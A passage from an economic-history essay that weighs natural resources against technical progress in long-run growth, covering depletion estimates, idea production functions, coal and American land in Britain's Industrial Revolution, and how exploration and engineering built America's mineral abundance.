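| **Total** | **19.4** | **0.309** |

The total would reduce growth in output per head from 1.6 to about 1.3 percent a year. Nordhaus called the figures extremely tentative. They leave out problems such as tropical deforestation, and the warming estimate was a compromise in a field that had barely begun.

Weitzman (1999), in *Pricing the Limits to Growth from Minerals Depletion*, used prices instead of forecasting supply and demand. If buyers and sellers expected oil to become very scarce, owners would hold it back for later, and its price would already be high. Weitzman compared the actual world with an imaginary one in which minerals flowed forever at the current rate and extraction cost. Under the model's assumptions, the average loss from living in the actual world equals current resource rents divided by net output.

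Rents on 14 minerals came to $341 billion in 1994, or about 1.5 percent of the world's net output of $22.2 trillion. Future technical progress makes consumption larger with or without depletion, and allowing for it reduced the loss from depletion to about 1.1 percent of consumption. Weitzman found it hard to see how the figure could go much above 2 percent. Technical progress was worth about 40 times as much as the loss from depletion.

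Nordhaus's figures for fuels and other minerals imply a loss of about 12 percent of output in 2050, compared with Weitzman's 1 percent, but the two numbers measure different things. Weitzman averaged over all future years and discounted at 5 percent a year, so losses in the distant future count for little. Nordhaus also measured the loss against an imaginary world with unlimited fuel for a growing economy, while Weitzman's imaginary world has only as much fuel each year as people were already using. Both estimates imply that depletion affects output less than technical progress does, but Weitzman's depends on traders having judged the distant future correctly.

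### Why ideas escape the limit

In the formula, population growth dilutes natural resources but not A. If the population doubles, each worker has half as much land but just as many ideas. Ideas also have no equivalent of μ, because use does not deplete them.

This is why Romer's point that ideas are nonrival matters for growth. The Nobel committee adds in *Economic Growth, Technological Change, and Climate Change* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2018) that an idea from anywhere can help people produce goods or more ideas anywhere else, at the time or later.

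Solow assumed that technology improved at a steady rate and did not explain why. Romer made the improvement depend on how much firms choose to spend on research. According to the Academy, markets produce new technology but generally not the efficient amount, because other people also benefit from a firm's new designs.

Nonrivalry explains why old ideas remain useful, but growth also requires new ones.

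### How research produces ideas

Economists describe the supply of new ideas with an idea production function:

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^φ

The left side is the amount of new knowledge produced per year. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ is positive if existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier, and negative if discoveries get harder because people find the easy ideas first.

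Dividing by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

gA = θ·R^λ·A^(φ−1)

Romer's model is the case where λ and φ both equal one. The growth rate gA then equals θ·R, which does not depend on A. A constant number of researchers therefore produces constant exponential growth, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate permanently.

The economist Charles Jones showed in 1995 that this did not fit American experience. Research effort had grown enormously, but economic growth had not sped up. Jones therefore made φ less than one. Each increase in A now makes further percentage gains harder, so growth can stay constant only if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. That requires λ·gR = (1−φ)·gA, or

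gA = λ·gR/(1−φ)

If research effort stops growing, the growth rate of knowledge gradually falls to zero. People keep having ideas, but each year's ideas add a smaller percentage to what they already know.

Bloom and colleagues measured the decline directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate by the number of researchers needed to produce it, and found that this ratio, research productivity, was falling in the economy as a whole and in individual fields such as computer chips and crops. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes their estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years, which means the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth in GDP per person constant.

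Aggregate research productivity can fall even if each product is as easy to improve as before. As the number of products grows, researchers are spread over more of them, and work on one may not help another. In the Foundation's example, research on pizza does not necessarily improve hamburgers. But research productivity has also declined within individual fields, which suggests that the growing number of products is not the whole explanation.

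According to the Foundation, Bloom and colleagues estimate the return to research at 0.32, which corresponds to λ/(1−φ) in the formula. If research effort doubles every 13 years, it grows by about 5.5 percent a year, which would raise A by about 1.7 percent a year. In Jones's model, a sudden increase in researchers has the same kind of effect as an oil discovery. A one-time doubling of their number would eventually leave A about 25 percent higher than otherwise, with no lasting effect on its growth rate.

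Population growth now lowers output per worker by spreading land and minerals over more people, but raises it by allowing more research. If population and research effort both grow at 1 percent a year, an exponent of 0.32 gives growth in A of 0.32 percent a year. With the earlier values of α and β and negligible depletion, output per worker grows by (0.32 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 0.3 percent a year. Population growth is a net benefit in this example, but output per worker grows far more slowly than is usual in most rich countries.

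Research effort has grown faster than population because a rising share of people do research, but that share cannot rise forever. Noah Smith (2024) recounts in *How long can we sustain economic growth?* that Jones therefore expects slower population growth to limit economic growth, with AI scientists as the only way out.

### Single inventions and slow windfalls

In the example economy, a single invention that raises A by 10 percent eventually raises output by about 15 percent. After that, it adds nothing to growth, and the same is true of a resource discovery. It is easier to keep inventing than to keep discovering resources, because earlier inventions do not run out and a 1 percent improvement in A raises output as much as a 10 percent increase in resources.

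Even continuing technical progress may not produce a constant growth rate. The economist Thomas Philippon, whom the Foundation quotes, argues that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by roughly equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages. If TFP starts at 100 and rises by two points a year, it grows by 2 percent in the first year but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200. In 130 years of American data, Philippon finds that the size of the yearly increase changed only once, around 1930, after the large-scale adoption of electricity. On this view, a major technology can raise the yearly increase for decades, but the percentage growth rate still declines between such technologies.

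Windfalls can also take decades to have their full effect. In the example economy, if buildings and machines lose 5 percent of their value a year, half of the additional gain from new investment arrives within about 20 years. The country may take longer to exploit the discovery itself. If it doubles its resource use gradually over 30 years, it adds roughly 0.3 percentage points to annual growth during that time.

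### When gains turned into population

The formula treats population growth as given. Before industrialisation, higher incomes tended to make populations grow, because better-fed people had more surviving children. More people then had to share the land, and income per head fell back towards subsistence. Thomas Malthus described this mechanism.

If income per head always returns to the same level, long-run growth per worker is zero, and the formula becomes

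n = gN + gA/β

More land then leads to proportionally more people. Better technology also increases the population, by an amount that depends on land's share of income. If that share is 0.5, a 10 percent improvement in A eventually supports about 21 percent more people at the old standard of living. Even steady invention only makes the population grow.

In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor compared countries over the years 1 to 1500 and found that those with more productive land or more advanced technology had significantly denser populations but were not significantly richer. For most of history, then, whether a gain came from a resource or a technology made little difference to how well people lived. Technical progress could raise living standards permanently only once it outpaced population growth, or once people stopped having more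 children as they grew richer.

The potato is hard to classify as either a windfall or a technology. Old World farmers received it from the Americas without having invented it, as with a windfall. But Andean farmers had created the crop by selecting and breeding wild plants, and it spread by copying, like a technology, because a farmer who planted a few tubers could soon supply the neighbours. It also let the same field feed more people, though a region's gains depended on how much land it had with suitable soil and climate.

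In *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian measured the potato's effect by comparing regions more and less suited to growing it, before and after it arrived. By their most conservative estimate, the crop accounted for about a quarter of the growth in Old World population and urbanisation between 1700 and 1900. Much of the gain went into feeding more people, as Malthus would have expected. The growth of cities suggests that it also freed some people to work outside farming.

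## Coal and New World land in Britain's Industrial Revolution

Britain became the first country to industrialise, between about 1760 and 1850. Textile work moved from cottages into factories, ironmakers switched from charcoal to coke (purified coal), and steam engines spread from mines to mills and railways. The population grew, as it had after earlier gains in output, but this time living standards eventually rose too.

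Britain had a resource windfall and a run of inventions at the same time, so economic historians disagree about how much each contributed to the Industrial Revolution. The resources were British coal and American land, which grew cotton and sugar for British buyers. Few historians think that these resources alone would have industrialized Britain. The main dispute is over how far Britain could have industrialized with its inventors and mechanics but without the coal and land.

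### The case for coal and land

The historian E. A. Wrigley calls every economy before the Industrial Revolution "organic", meaning that it got nearly all its energy from plants. Food and fodder powered people and animals, and wood supplied heat. Even iron needed land, because smelting 10,000 tons of it with charcoal meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland. Producing more iron or wool therefore left less land for food. In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley points out that Adam Smith and David Ricardo expected growth to stop for this reason.

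Coal also comes from plants, but from plants that grew over millions of years, so burning it takes up almost no farmland. Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales show how much energy it added:

| Thousand terajoules a year | 1561–70 | 1700–09 | 1800–09 | 1850–59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and draught animals | 36 | 60 | 76 | 118 |
| Firewood | 21 | 22 | 19 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 14 | 26 |
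| Coal | 7 | 84 | 409 | 1,689 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **517** | **1,835** |

At first, coal could supply only heat. The steam engine turned heat into motion, so coal could then replace muscles as well as firewood. By 1800, British coal provided as much energy each year as 15 million acres of woodland, about a quarter of the country's area. Wrigley argues in *The Path to Sustained Growth* that an industrial revolution required a new source of energy. He considers coal necessary but not sufficient.

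Kenneth Pomeranz added American land to the argument in *The Great Divergence* (2000), which asks why Europe industrialised before China. He counted "ghost acres", the land Britain would have needed at home to replace what it imported. Replacing American cotton with wool would have taken about 23 million acres of sheep pasture in 1830, more than all of Britain's crop and pasture land. Including sugar and timber, the total was between 25 and 30 million acres.

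Most of that total depends on the choice of wool. Pomeranz estimated that Britain could have grown the same weight of flax or hemp on about half a million acres, but he thought this unrealistic because both crops needed a lot of labour and manure and were harder to spin by machine.

Robert Allen gives coal a different role in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that used coal and capital to save labour. Suppose a machine does the work of one person, burns a ton of coal a week and costs another 3 shillings a week in capital. If coal costs 5 shillings a ton and the worker earns 10 shillings a week, the machine saves 2 shillings a week. In a country where coal costs 12 shillings and the worker earns 8, it loses 7 shillings a week. Once engineers cut its coal use by two-thirds, it saves 1 shilling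 a week there. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, note that this can explain why industrialists adopted the new techniques first near cheap coal and only later elsewhere.

In Allen's account, coal helped cause technical change. If he is right, coal's share of national income greatly understates its importance, because the resulting inventions stayed valuable after they spread to places with little coal.

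### The case for knowledge and skill

Joel Mokyr argues in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’* (2021) that knowledge became the main driver of growth during the Industrial Revolution, as invention became routine. Earlier economies had grown mostly through wider markets and a finer division of labour, with only occasional invention.

This was a European achievement, and Britain accounted for only about 44 percent of the major inventions between 1750 and 1825. Mokyr argues that Britain's advantage was in people who could make inventions work, such as millwrights, instrument-makers and ironworkers, who made up perhaps 2 percent of the workforce. James Watt built an experimental steam engine in Scotland in 1768 but struggled with a badly fitting cylinder until he moved to a Birmingham metalworks in 1774. The French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson designed an advanced lathe about forty years before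 the English engineer Henry Maudslay did, but nobody in France developed it further. Employers across Europe began recruiting British mechanics before the Industrial Revolution, which Mokyr treats as the best evidence that British skills were a cause of industrialisation and not just a result of it.

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, tested the argument on the 41 counties of England, trying to explain the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831 and 1851. To measure skill at the start of industrialisation, they counted mechanics and toolmakers over sixty in the 1851 census by county of birth. Most of them had trained in the 1790s.

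Skill, farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets accounted for about 70 percent of the variation among counties in textile employment in 1831. A county with 1 percent more skilled men had about 2 percent more of its workforce in textiles, and one with 1 percent higher wages had about 6 percent less. Distance to coal explained no further variation. Because new mills might have attracted mechanics, Kelly and colleagues also predicted skill from the fee for a watchmaking apprenticeship between 1750 and 1780, which was lower where there were many skilled masters. This barely changed the results. The conclusions about wages, skill and coal are the same in the published version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023).

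The result makes sense for early textiles because mills mostly ran on water power. Steam supplied only about a fifth of Britain's industrial power in 1800 and did not overtake water until around 1830. By 1870 it supplied 90 percent.

But coal also helped create the skills. It was a cheap source of heat for metalworking, and generations of smiths and founders had learned their trades near the pits. In the 2020 study, a county half as far from coal had roughly 30 percent more mechanics. If 1 percent more mechanics meant 2 percent more textile employment, halving the distance to coal would have raised the textile share by about 70 percent. This is a rough calculation from a small number of counties, but it shows why the lack of a separate coal effect does not make coal irrelevant, since a regression that accounts for skill already accounts for much of what coal did. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge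 this role for coal and reject only the idea that early mills depended on it for power.

Their wage result is more of a problem for Allen, because the counties that mechanised were the ones with cheap labour. They add that French workers were no cheaper than English ones after allowing for how much each produced. Allen could reply that his theory concerns wages relative to the price of coal, which was cheap in much of the low-wage north. A comparison among English counties also cannot show whether inventors would have designed the same machines in a country where all labour was cheap.

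### Evidence from coal leases

Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, measured what coal in the ground was worth. They collected more than 200 leases from north-east England under which mine operators paid landowners for each ton they extracted. These payments, the resource rent on coal, averaged only about 10 percent of the price at the pithead.

Clark and Jacks used the rents to test whether Britain had been running short of easily mined coal. An owner who expects the rent on a ton to rise faster than the rate of interest should leave the coal in the ground. If miners had expected deeper seams to be far more expensive to mine, rents on shallow coal would already have been high, much as Weitzman argued for the price of oil. Clark and Jacks simulated a coalfield where extraction costs would rise from 4.5 to 23 shillings a ton within 40 years. Rents on its shallow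 seams were 3.5 shillings a ton, about ten times what landowners actually received in the 1740s.

Colliery owners paid to keep rival pits shut. One group spent £300 a year from 1734 to 1776 to stop production at a colliery near the Tyne. They would not have needed to pay if that colliery's owner had expected to gain by leaving the coal in the ground for later.

Clark and Jacks conclude that miners could have greatly expanded output with the methods of the 1740s. Coal output grew because Britain had more people, higher incomes, new ways of making iron and cheaper transport. Productivity in the mines rose by about 0.1 percent a year between the 1760s and 1860s, compared with 3.1 percent in cotton textiles. National output in the 1860s would have been 0.2 percent lower without any improvement in mining, and at least 23 percent lower without the improvements in textiles.

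The mining figure is a lower bound because it assumes that miners were still working seams as good as those of the 1740s. The low rents could also reflect landowners' confidence in future technology. If landowners expected better pumps and ventilation to keep deep mining cheap, they would have had no reason to hold back shallow coal.

The leases are much better evidence about the value of owning coal. If the same coal had been in the Netherlands, England would have lost rents worth 0.1 to 0.2 percent of its national income and would have had to ship the coal home. Clark and Jacks estimate that if shipping every ton had cost as much as shipping it from Newcastle to London, the extra cost would have been about 3.9 percent of GDP. That loss would have been noticeable, but hardly enough to prevent an industrial revolution.

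### A little less coal and no coal at all

Coal rents are a poor guide to what would have happened in a world without coal. The rent on a ton of coal depends on how much cheaper that ton is to mine than the next available one. Rents are therefore low where good coal is plentiful, even if coal is very useful.

The demand curve in Clark and Jacks's simulation illustrates the difference. They assumed that London would buy 1.8 million tons a year at 22 shillings a ton, close to the actual price in the 1740s, and none at 40 shillings. Some buyers would therefore have paid almost 18 shillings a ton more than they did, and others hardly any more. The average gain to buyers was 9 shillings a ton, about 25 times the landowner's rent. Clark and Jacks did not design the curve to measure this gain, so the exact ratio means little, but losing one seam would clearly have cost London far less than losing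 all its coal.

Shares of national income have the same limitation. Coal mining produced about 1.6 percent of GDP between 1760 and 1869, but that share can be used to estimate only the effect of small changes in coal use. The effect of a large change depends on how easily other things can replace coal. The table below shows an economy where coal has a 2 percent share, with two values for the elasticity of substitution between coal and everything else.

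| Reduction in coal use, percent | Loss of output, elasticity of 1 | Loss of output, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 90 | 4.5 percent | 15 percent |
| 99 | 8.8 percent | 66 percent |

An economist who saw only small changes in coal use could not tell these economies apart.

Clark and Jacks considered a Europe without coal, using the price of firewood, its closest substitute. English households burned about 22 million tons of coal a year in the 1860s. Growing enough firewood in England to replace it would have taken 25 million acres, nearly all of the country's farmland, but forests around the Baltic and in Canada could have supplied the wood. Household fuel would have cost about twice as much, a loss of at most 2 percent of GDP. Industry would have lost at least another 4 percent of GDP if it had kept using as much energy. Fernihough and O'Rourke quote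 a lower total loss, no more than 4 percent of GDP, from the version of the paper published in 2007.

These losses are still modest, but Clark and Jacks calculate them by assuming that wood would have stayed affordable while Britain bought enormous amounts of it. Households used only about 35 percent of the coal. At English yields, replacing all the coal would have taken about 72 million acres of managed woodland, more than the area of Britain. Clark and Jacks accept that such demand would probably have raised the cost of wood, and that their calculations become less reliable the further they move from actual conditions. They think ironmaking would have moved to the Baltic, with modest effects on British growth.

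Mokyr and other sceptics reply that engineers would have got around the shortage by building better waterwheels and furnaces that used less fuel, and that inventors who worked on using coal would have worked on replacing it. Supporters of the coal argument respond that coal was a small part of costs only because it was so cheap. The historian Theo Balderston points out that between 1875 and 1884 the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton.

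The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Clark and Jacks argue in the published version of their study that the textile revolution would have been well under way by the 1830s, before energy became a serious constraint. Wrigley could accept that, since his complaint in the VoxEU article is that historians have concentrated on how the Industrial Revolution began and neglected why growth didn't then stop. The evidence that industrialisation could have managed without much coal seems good for the early stages, but is much weaker for the railways, steamships and steelworks that came later.

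### Where Europe's cities grew

Fernihough and O'Rourke studied coal's effect on the populations of 2,147 cities in and around Europe between 1300 and 1900. They measured each city's distance from the nearest of 124 major coalfields and tested whether nearby cities began to grow faster once coal-using technologies arrived, the same approach Nunn and Qian had used for the potato. They controlled for lasting differences between cities, changes affecting a whole country, access to rivers and coasts, terrain, and the suitability of the land for crops.

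Mining companies might have opened coalfields because there were cities nearby. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore also used each city's distance from Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal. These rocks formed about 300 million years ago, so the location of cities could not have affected where they are.

Before 1750, cities near coal were not clearly larger than other cities. After 1750 they grew faster, first in Britain and later on the Continent. Fernihough and O'Rourke conclude that Wrigley was right, "and spectacularly so", and attribute about 60 percent of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900 to the new coal-using technologies.

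The timing is strong evidence that coal affected where cities grew, but the 60 percent figure is much less secure. If two towns each have 10,000 people and 5,000 move from one to the other because it has coal, one town becomes three times as large as the other, but their combined population does not change. A comparison between cities cannot separate such movement from growth that would not otherwise have happened. Allowing for national trends removes shifts between countries, but the comparison still includes movement within each country.

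The figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of distance. Fernihough and O'Rourke measured closeness to coal as the logarithm of 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres. To estimate how large cities would have been without coal, they subtracted the entire effect of this variable. This is equivalent to placing every city 10,000 kilometres from coal, much further than any real European city was. If they had set the zero point at 1,000 kilometres, the share attributed to coal would have been smaller.

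City populations are also not the same as income, as Fernihough and O'Rourke acknowledge. A coal town could grow quickly because it offered many jobs, even if its people were not much richer than people elsewhere.

### Coal and the limit on population

Tepper and Borowiecki (2013), in *Accounting for Breakout in Britain*, returned to Wrigley's original concern, the limit that land sets on growth. They calculated the fastest rate at which Britain's population could have grown without reducing income per head. Their formula adds capital to the Malthusian one from the previous section:

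n = gN + (gA + α·gk)/β

gk is the growth of capital per worker, and β is still the resource share of income. A smaller β raises the limit because each additional worker depends less on a fixed amount of land. Coal enters through gN, as if it were extra land.

| Percentage points a year | 1780–1800 | 1830–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress, with the economy's structure as in 1600 | 1.46 | 3.15 |
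| Structural change, mainly the declining importance of land | 0.58 | 7.32 |
| Combined effect of these two changes | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| More capital per worker | 0.18 | 1.48 |
| Coal | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Improvements to land | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| **Sustainable population growth** | **2.83** | **13.19** |

Britain's population never grew by more than about 1.5 percent a year, and the limit was already above that rate by the 1780s. Coal did little to raise the limit, especially at the start.

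But Tepper and Borowiecki had to decide how much land a ton of coal was worth, and they used market prices. In 1800, the firewood from one acre cost the same as 7.6 tons of coal. At that rate, British coal replaced fewer than 2 million acres, compared with Wrigley's estimate of 15 million. Their alternative estimates ranged from 0.38 tons of coal per acre, based on energy, to 50 tons, based on rents. Even with the estimates most favourable to coal, coal alone could have lifted the limit far enough only from the middle of the nineteenth century.

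The low price of coal again reflects how plentiful it was. Without coal, demand for firewood would have pushed up the price of wood and the rent on woodland, and β might have fallen much less. Some of the 7.32 points for structural change may therefore be due to coal. Tepper and Borowiecki acknowledge that coal encouraged industry to grow around the pits, and that their accounts do not show what ultimately caused the change. They conclude that anyone who gives coal a large role must argue that its effects went far beyond what its producers earned, as Wrigley and Allen both do.

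### How much American land mattered

In *Made in America?* (2008), Gregory Clark, Kevin O'Rourke and Alan Taylor tested the importance of trade by removing it from models of Britain and its trading partners in 1760 and 1850. They found that Britain needed foreign markets for its rapidly growing textile output, but that trade with the Americas mattered much less than trade with the rest of the world.

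Pomeranz's ghost acres measure how much British land it would have taken to replace American goods, whereas Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor assumed Britain could have traded with other regions instead. Pomeranz doubted that those regions could have supplied enough. Farmers in eastern Europe had little use for British manufactures, so they had less reason to export more grain and timber. Slave plantations in the Americas specialised in a few export crops and had to buy much of their food and cloth, which kept them exporting.

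Tepper and Borowiecki report a simulation by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley that held Britain's agricultural imports at their 1770 level. Income per head in 1841 would have been 8 percent higher, because the growth of trade had lowered the price of Britain's exports relative to its imports, and this loss outweighed the gain from specialising in manufacturing. But Britain would have depended more on its land, with resources earning 17 percent of national income instead of 11. Sustainable population growth would have been about 9.5 percent a year in the middle of the century, still several times what Britain needed.

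Mokyr further objects that France, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands also had Atlantic colonies but did not industrialise first. By the time cotton became central to Atlantic trade, the places that grew it were no longer British colonies.

These results suggest that American land made Britain richer, or at least less dependent on its own land, but was not essential. But they are estimates of how prices and production would have adjusted, and cannot show whether inventors would have worked as hard on cotton machinery if cotton had been scarce.

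### Coal that lay little used

If coal was so valuable, why didn't other countries that had it use more of it? Pomeranz's explanation for China is mainly geographical. Its large deposits were in the north, far from the richest and most commercial regions near the southern coast. British mines also tended to flood, so miners had a reason to buy early steam pumps even though the pumps wasted huge amounts of fuel. Many northern Chinese mines were dry, and fire was a greater danger than flooding.

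Distance from coal is a less convincing explanation within Europe. Dutch merchants could buy coal from the Tyne for little more than people paid in much of southern England, but the Netherlands industrialised late. Coal in Ireland cost two to two and a half times as much as in Britain. Mokyr calculated that fuel was at most 4 percent of costs outside metalworking, so Ireland's lower wages should have more than made up for the difference.

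The English had known about their coal since the Middle Ages. According to *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*, coal overtook firewood there in the early seventeenth century, more than a hundred years before the Industrial Revolution and over two centuries before it did so worldwide. Most of the early demand was for heat, especially in homes. The long delay between coal's overtaking firewood and the Industrial Revolution counts against the idea that plentiful coal was enough to start rapid growth. British workers also gained generations of practice with a difficult fuel during that time.

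That practice was hard to transfer. Coal varies in its chemistry and ash, and furnace workers learned by experience how to keep an even heat with the local kind. After the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman found a way to make high-quality steel in Sheffield in the 1740s, local competitors soon copied it, but French manufacturers could not produce the same steel reliably, even with strong government support. In the following decades, ironmasters in France and elsewhere hired British workers to teach them. By the middle of the nineteenth century, coke furnaces and steam engines were in use on all the coalfields of northern France, Belgium and western Germany.

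## How technology created America's mineral abundance

Just before the First World War, Australia had the highest output per hour of work of any country. The economic historian Angus Maddison showed this in his 1982 estimates but left Australia out when he named the world's productivity leaders. In a footnote, he called it a "special case" because its lead came largely from natural resources rather than technical achievement or man-made capital.

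Wright (1990), in *The Origins of American Industrial Success, 1879-1940*, drew attention to this footnote and asked whether the United States might also have been a special case. The country overtook Britain as the largest manufacturer between 1880 and 1900, and by 1913 it also led the world in coal, copper, iron ore, zinc, lead and oil. Wright concluded that minerals were central to American success, but that Americans had so many of them mainly because they had explored and mined their land earlier and more thoroughly than people elsewhere. If so, much of the growth in American natural capital (N in the production function) came from better know-how (A).

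### What American factories exported

A country tends to export goods that use a lot of whatever it has in abundance, so Wright looked for the source of American strength in the country's trade. For each of about a hundred industries, Wright estimated the capital per worker, the average wage (a rough sign of skill) and the non-renewable resources that went into the product, including those its suppliers used. Wright then averaged these figures separately for American exports and imports of manufactured goods. The averages leave out trade in raw materials, so they include copper wire but not copper ore.

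| Exports relative to imports | 1879 | 1899 | 1909 | 1914 | 1928 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker | 1.61 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.05 |
| Average wage | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Non-renewable resources | 1.96 | 1.66 | 2.15 | 2.40 | 1.75 | 1.10 |

In 1914, American exports contained 2.4 times as much in non-renewable resources as imports did. This was the largest of the three differences, and it grew between 1899 and 1914, as the United States was becoming the leading industrial power. The lead in capital per worker shrank over the same period.

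American export industries paid higher average wages than other industries. Wright found that this was less because their workers were more skilled than because they employed few women and children, whom employers paid less. In 1910, immigrants and their sons made up more than 60 percent of the country's machine operatives. Steel and car makers paid unskilled men well because the work was hard and dangerous.

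Capital mattered mostly in combination with minerals. In Wright's analysis of net exports by industry in 1928, capital, resources and the employment of women and children together accounted for 15 percent of the variation. Replacing the separate measures of capital and resources with their product raised this to 25 percent. American industry used a lot of capital, apparently because smelters, refineries and rolling mills need so much.

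The study has limits. Wright used the same production figures for every year (from 1899 for capital and 1947 for resources), so the table reflects changes in which goods people traded but not in how factories made them. He also treated foreign goods as if Americans had made them. Because exports were a small part of what most American industries produced, the results cannot show how much of the lead in output per hour came from minerals.

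They do fit what is known about particular industries. Iron and steel goods, including machinery and cars, rose from 5.5 percent of manufactured exports in 1879 to 37.5 percent in 1929, or just over half with petroleum products included. Ford's British company paid at least 50 percent more for steel than its American parent did.

### Mining ahead of the rest of the world

If geology alone explained America's mineral abundance, the country's share of world mineral output should have been close to its share of the world's deposits. *The Origins of American Resource Abundance* (David and Wright, 1996) compares the two shares, using output in 1913 and reserves known in 1989. It adds back to the reserves everything mined in between, in case the United States had used up its share. *Mineral Resources and Economic Development* (Wright and Czelusta, 2004) gives the same comparison for Latin America.

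| Percent of world total | US output, 1913 | US reserves, with later output added back | Latin American output, 1913 | Latin American reserves, with later output added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 65 | 19.8 | 7.4 | 21.8 |
| Copper | 56 | 19.9 | 12.6 | 26.5 |
| Coal | 39 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Bauxite (aluminium ore) | 37 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 29.4 |
| Zinc | 37 | 14.0 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Iron ore | 36 | 11.6 | 0.02 | 12.0 |
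| Lead | 34 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 13.2 |

The two regions had similar amounts of iron ore, but in 1913 the United States mined well over a thousand times as much. The United States also supplied over a third of the world's bauxite, though it had only half a percent of the world's reserves.

Wright and Czelusta go too far in inferring that American geology was "not particularly favorable". The United States has about 6 percent of the world's land, and for six of the seven minerals in the table its share of reserves was roughly two to four times that. Some of the difference could be because geologists had searched the country more thoroughly, even by 1989. That possibility also weakens the comparison, which uses reserves as a proxy for geology even though David and Wright argue that reserves depend on how hard people have looked.

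Europe also complicates the argument. European countries together mined more coal, iron ore, zinc, lead and bauxite than the United States did, on about half the area of the continental United States, and their output was even higher relative to their reserves. David and Wright accept that the United States may have had a geological advantage over the other industrial countries of the time. Their argument is most convincing for the contrast with Latin America, Russia and Australia.

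### Surveys, schools, laws and railways

Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1790 that North America had no gold or silver mines. Britain still mined more lead than the United States until the late 1870s and more coal until about 1900. The United States then became the largest producer, or close to it, of about a dozen minerals within forty years. David and Wright think that chance discoveries by settlers moving west do not easily explain this timing, especially since some of the fastest growth was in older regions, such as the coalfields of Pennsylvania.

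David and Wright conclude that mining law contributed to America's mineral abundance mainly by accommodating whatever the industry needed. The law is a popular explanation for that abundance because the United States, unlike most governments, claimed no ownership of the minerals under public land and let anyone search there and claim what they found. But Australia had similar rules, and Americans often ignored their own. Of some 6 million acres of coal land that passed into private hands between 1873 and 1906, buyers acquired only 7 percent under the law written for coal land and most of the rest by claiming it as farmland.

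Publicly funded geology probably mattered more. By 1860, 29 of the 33 states had paid for geological surveys. Michigan's state geologist reported rich copper deposits in 1840, and prospectors and mining companies rushed in. Congress created the US Geological Survey in 1879. Oilmen resisted its advice for years, saying that "geology never filled an oil tank". They changed their minds after 1911, when drillers at Cushing, Oklahoma, struck oil in an upward fold in the rock, the kind of place where geologists had predicted it would be. For the next fifteen years, most new oil finds came from mapping such folds at the surface.

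Americans also trained far more mining engineers than the British did. Columbia College in New York opened a mining school in 1864, and it soon produced more than twice as many graduates a year as the Royal School of Mines in London. By 1917 the United States had about 7,500 mining engineers.

Chile mined more copper than the United States until 1880 and had much richer ore. American firms then developed ways to dig up whole hillsides by machine and separate out the small amount of metal. Wright reports in *Natural Resource Industries* that these firms could profit from ore with less than 2 percent copper, at a time when Chilean ore yielded 10 to 13 percent. Each improvement in method made more ordinary rock worth mining. Ore grades fell as a result, but copper's inflation-adjusted price fell too, which suggests that copper was not running out.

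One discovery also made the next one cheaper. Prospectors looking for gold learned where the copper and zinc were, and a railway built to a silver mine lowered the cost of opening a lead mine nearby. In 1910, the editor of a world survey of iron ore noticed that regions geologists had properly investigated had much more known ore than regions where they had only guessed. In that survey, the United States had 22.6 percent of the world's known iron ore. By 1955 its share was 8.1 percent, mostly because geologists had found so much ore elsewhere.

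Australia, Maddison's special case, shows how minerals can go undiscovered when people stop looking. In 1938 its government banned iron ore exports after officials warned that the country would run short within little more than a generation. With no foreign buyers, companies had little reason to search for more. The government lifted the ban in the 1960s, and by 1967 Australia's proved reserves of high-grade ore were more than 40 times what they had been ten years earlier. Expectations mattered as well as policy. When the geologist Harry Evans saw miles of bauxite cliffs on the Queensland coast in 1955, he first thought something must be wrong with the bauxite, or somebody would have used it already.

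### The Mesabi iron range

Luck must have played a large part in some of the best deposits. The Mesabi range in Minnesota held a huge amount of rich iron ore, so near the surface that miners could scoop it up instead of tunnelling. Within a few years of the range opening in 1892, the price of iron ore fell from $5 or $6 a ton to $2 or $3, and between 1895 and 1900 the volume of American iron and steel exports grew more than sixfold (Irwin 2000, *How Did the United States Become a Net Exporter of Manufactured Goods?*).

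Irwin estimated that a 1 percent fall in the price of ore lowered the export price of American iron and steel goods by 0.34 percent. A 60 percent fall in ore prices therefore made these goods about 20 percent cheaper. Their prices were also falling by 0.8 percent a year, which Irwin attributed to rising productivity. At that rate, productivity growth would have taken 29 years to match the effect of the Mesabi ore.

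*Explaining America's Surge in Manufactured Exports, 1880-1913* (Irwin 2003), the published version of the study, gives lower figures: a 50 percent fall in ore prices and an effect equal to "over a decade's worth" of productivity growth. With the earlier method, the smaller fall in ore prices would have lowered the estimate only from 29 years to about 23, so Irwin's other estimates must have changed too. The published figure is safer to use, and it still means that a single range gave the industry more than ten years of progress almost at once.

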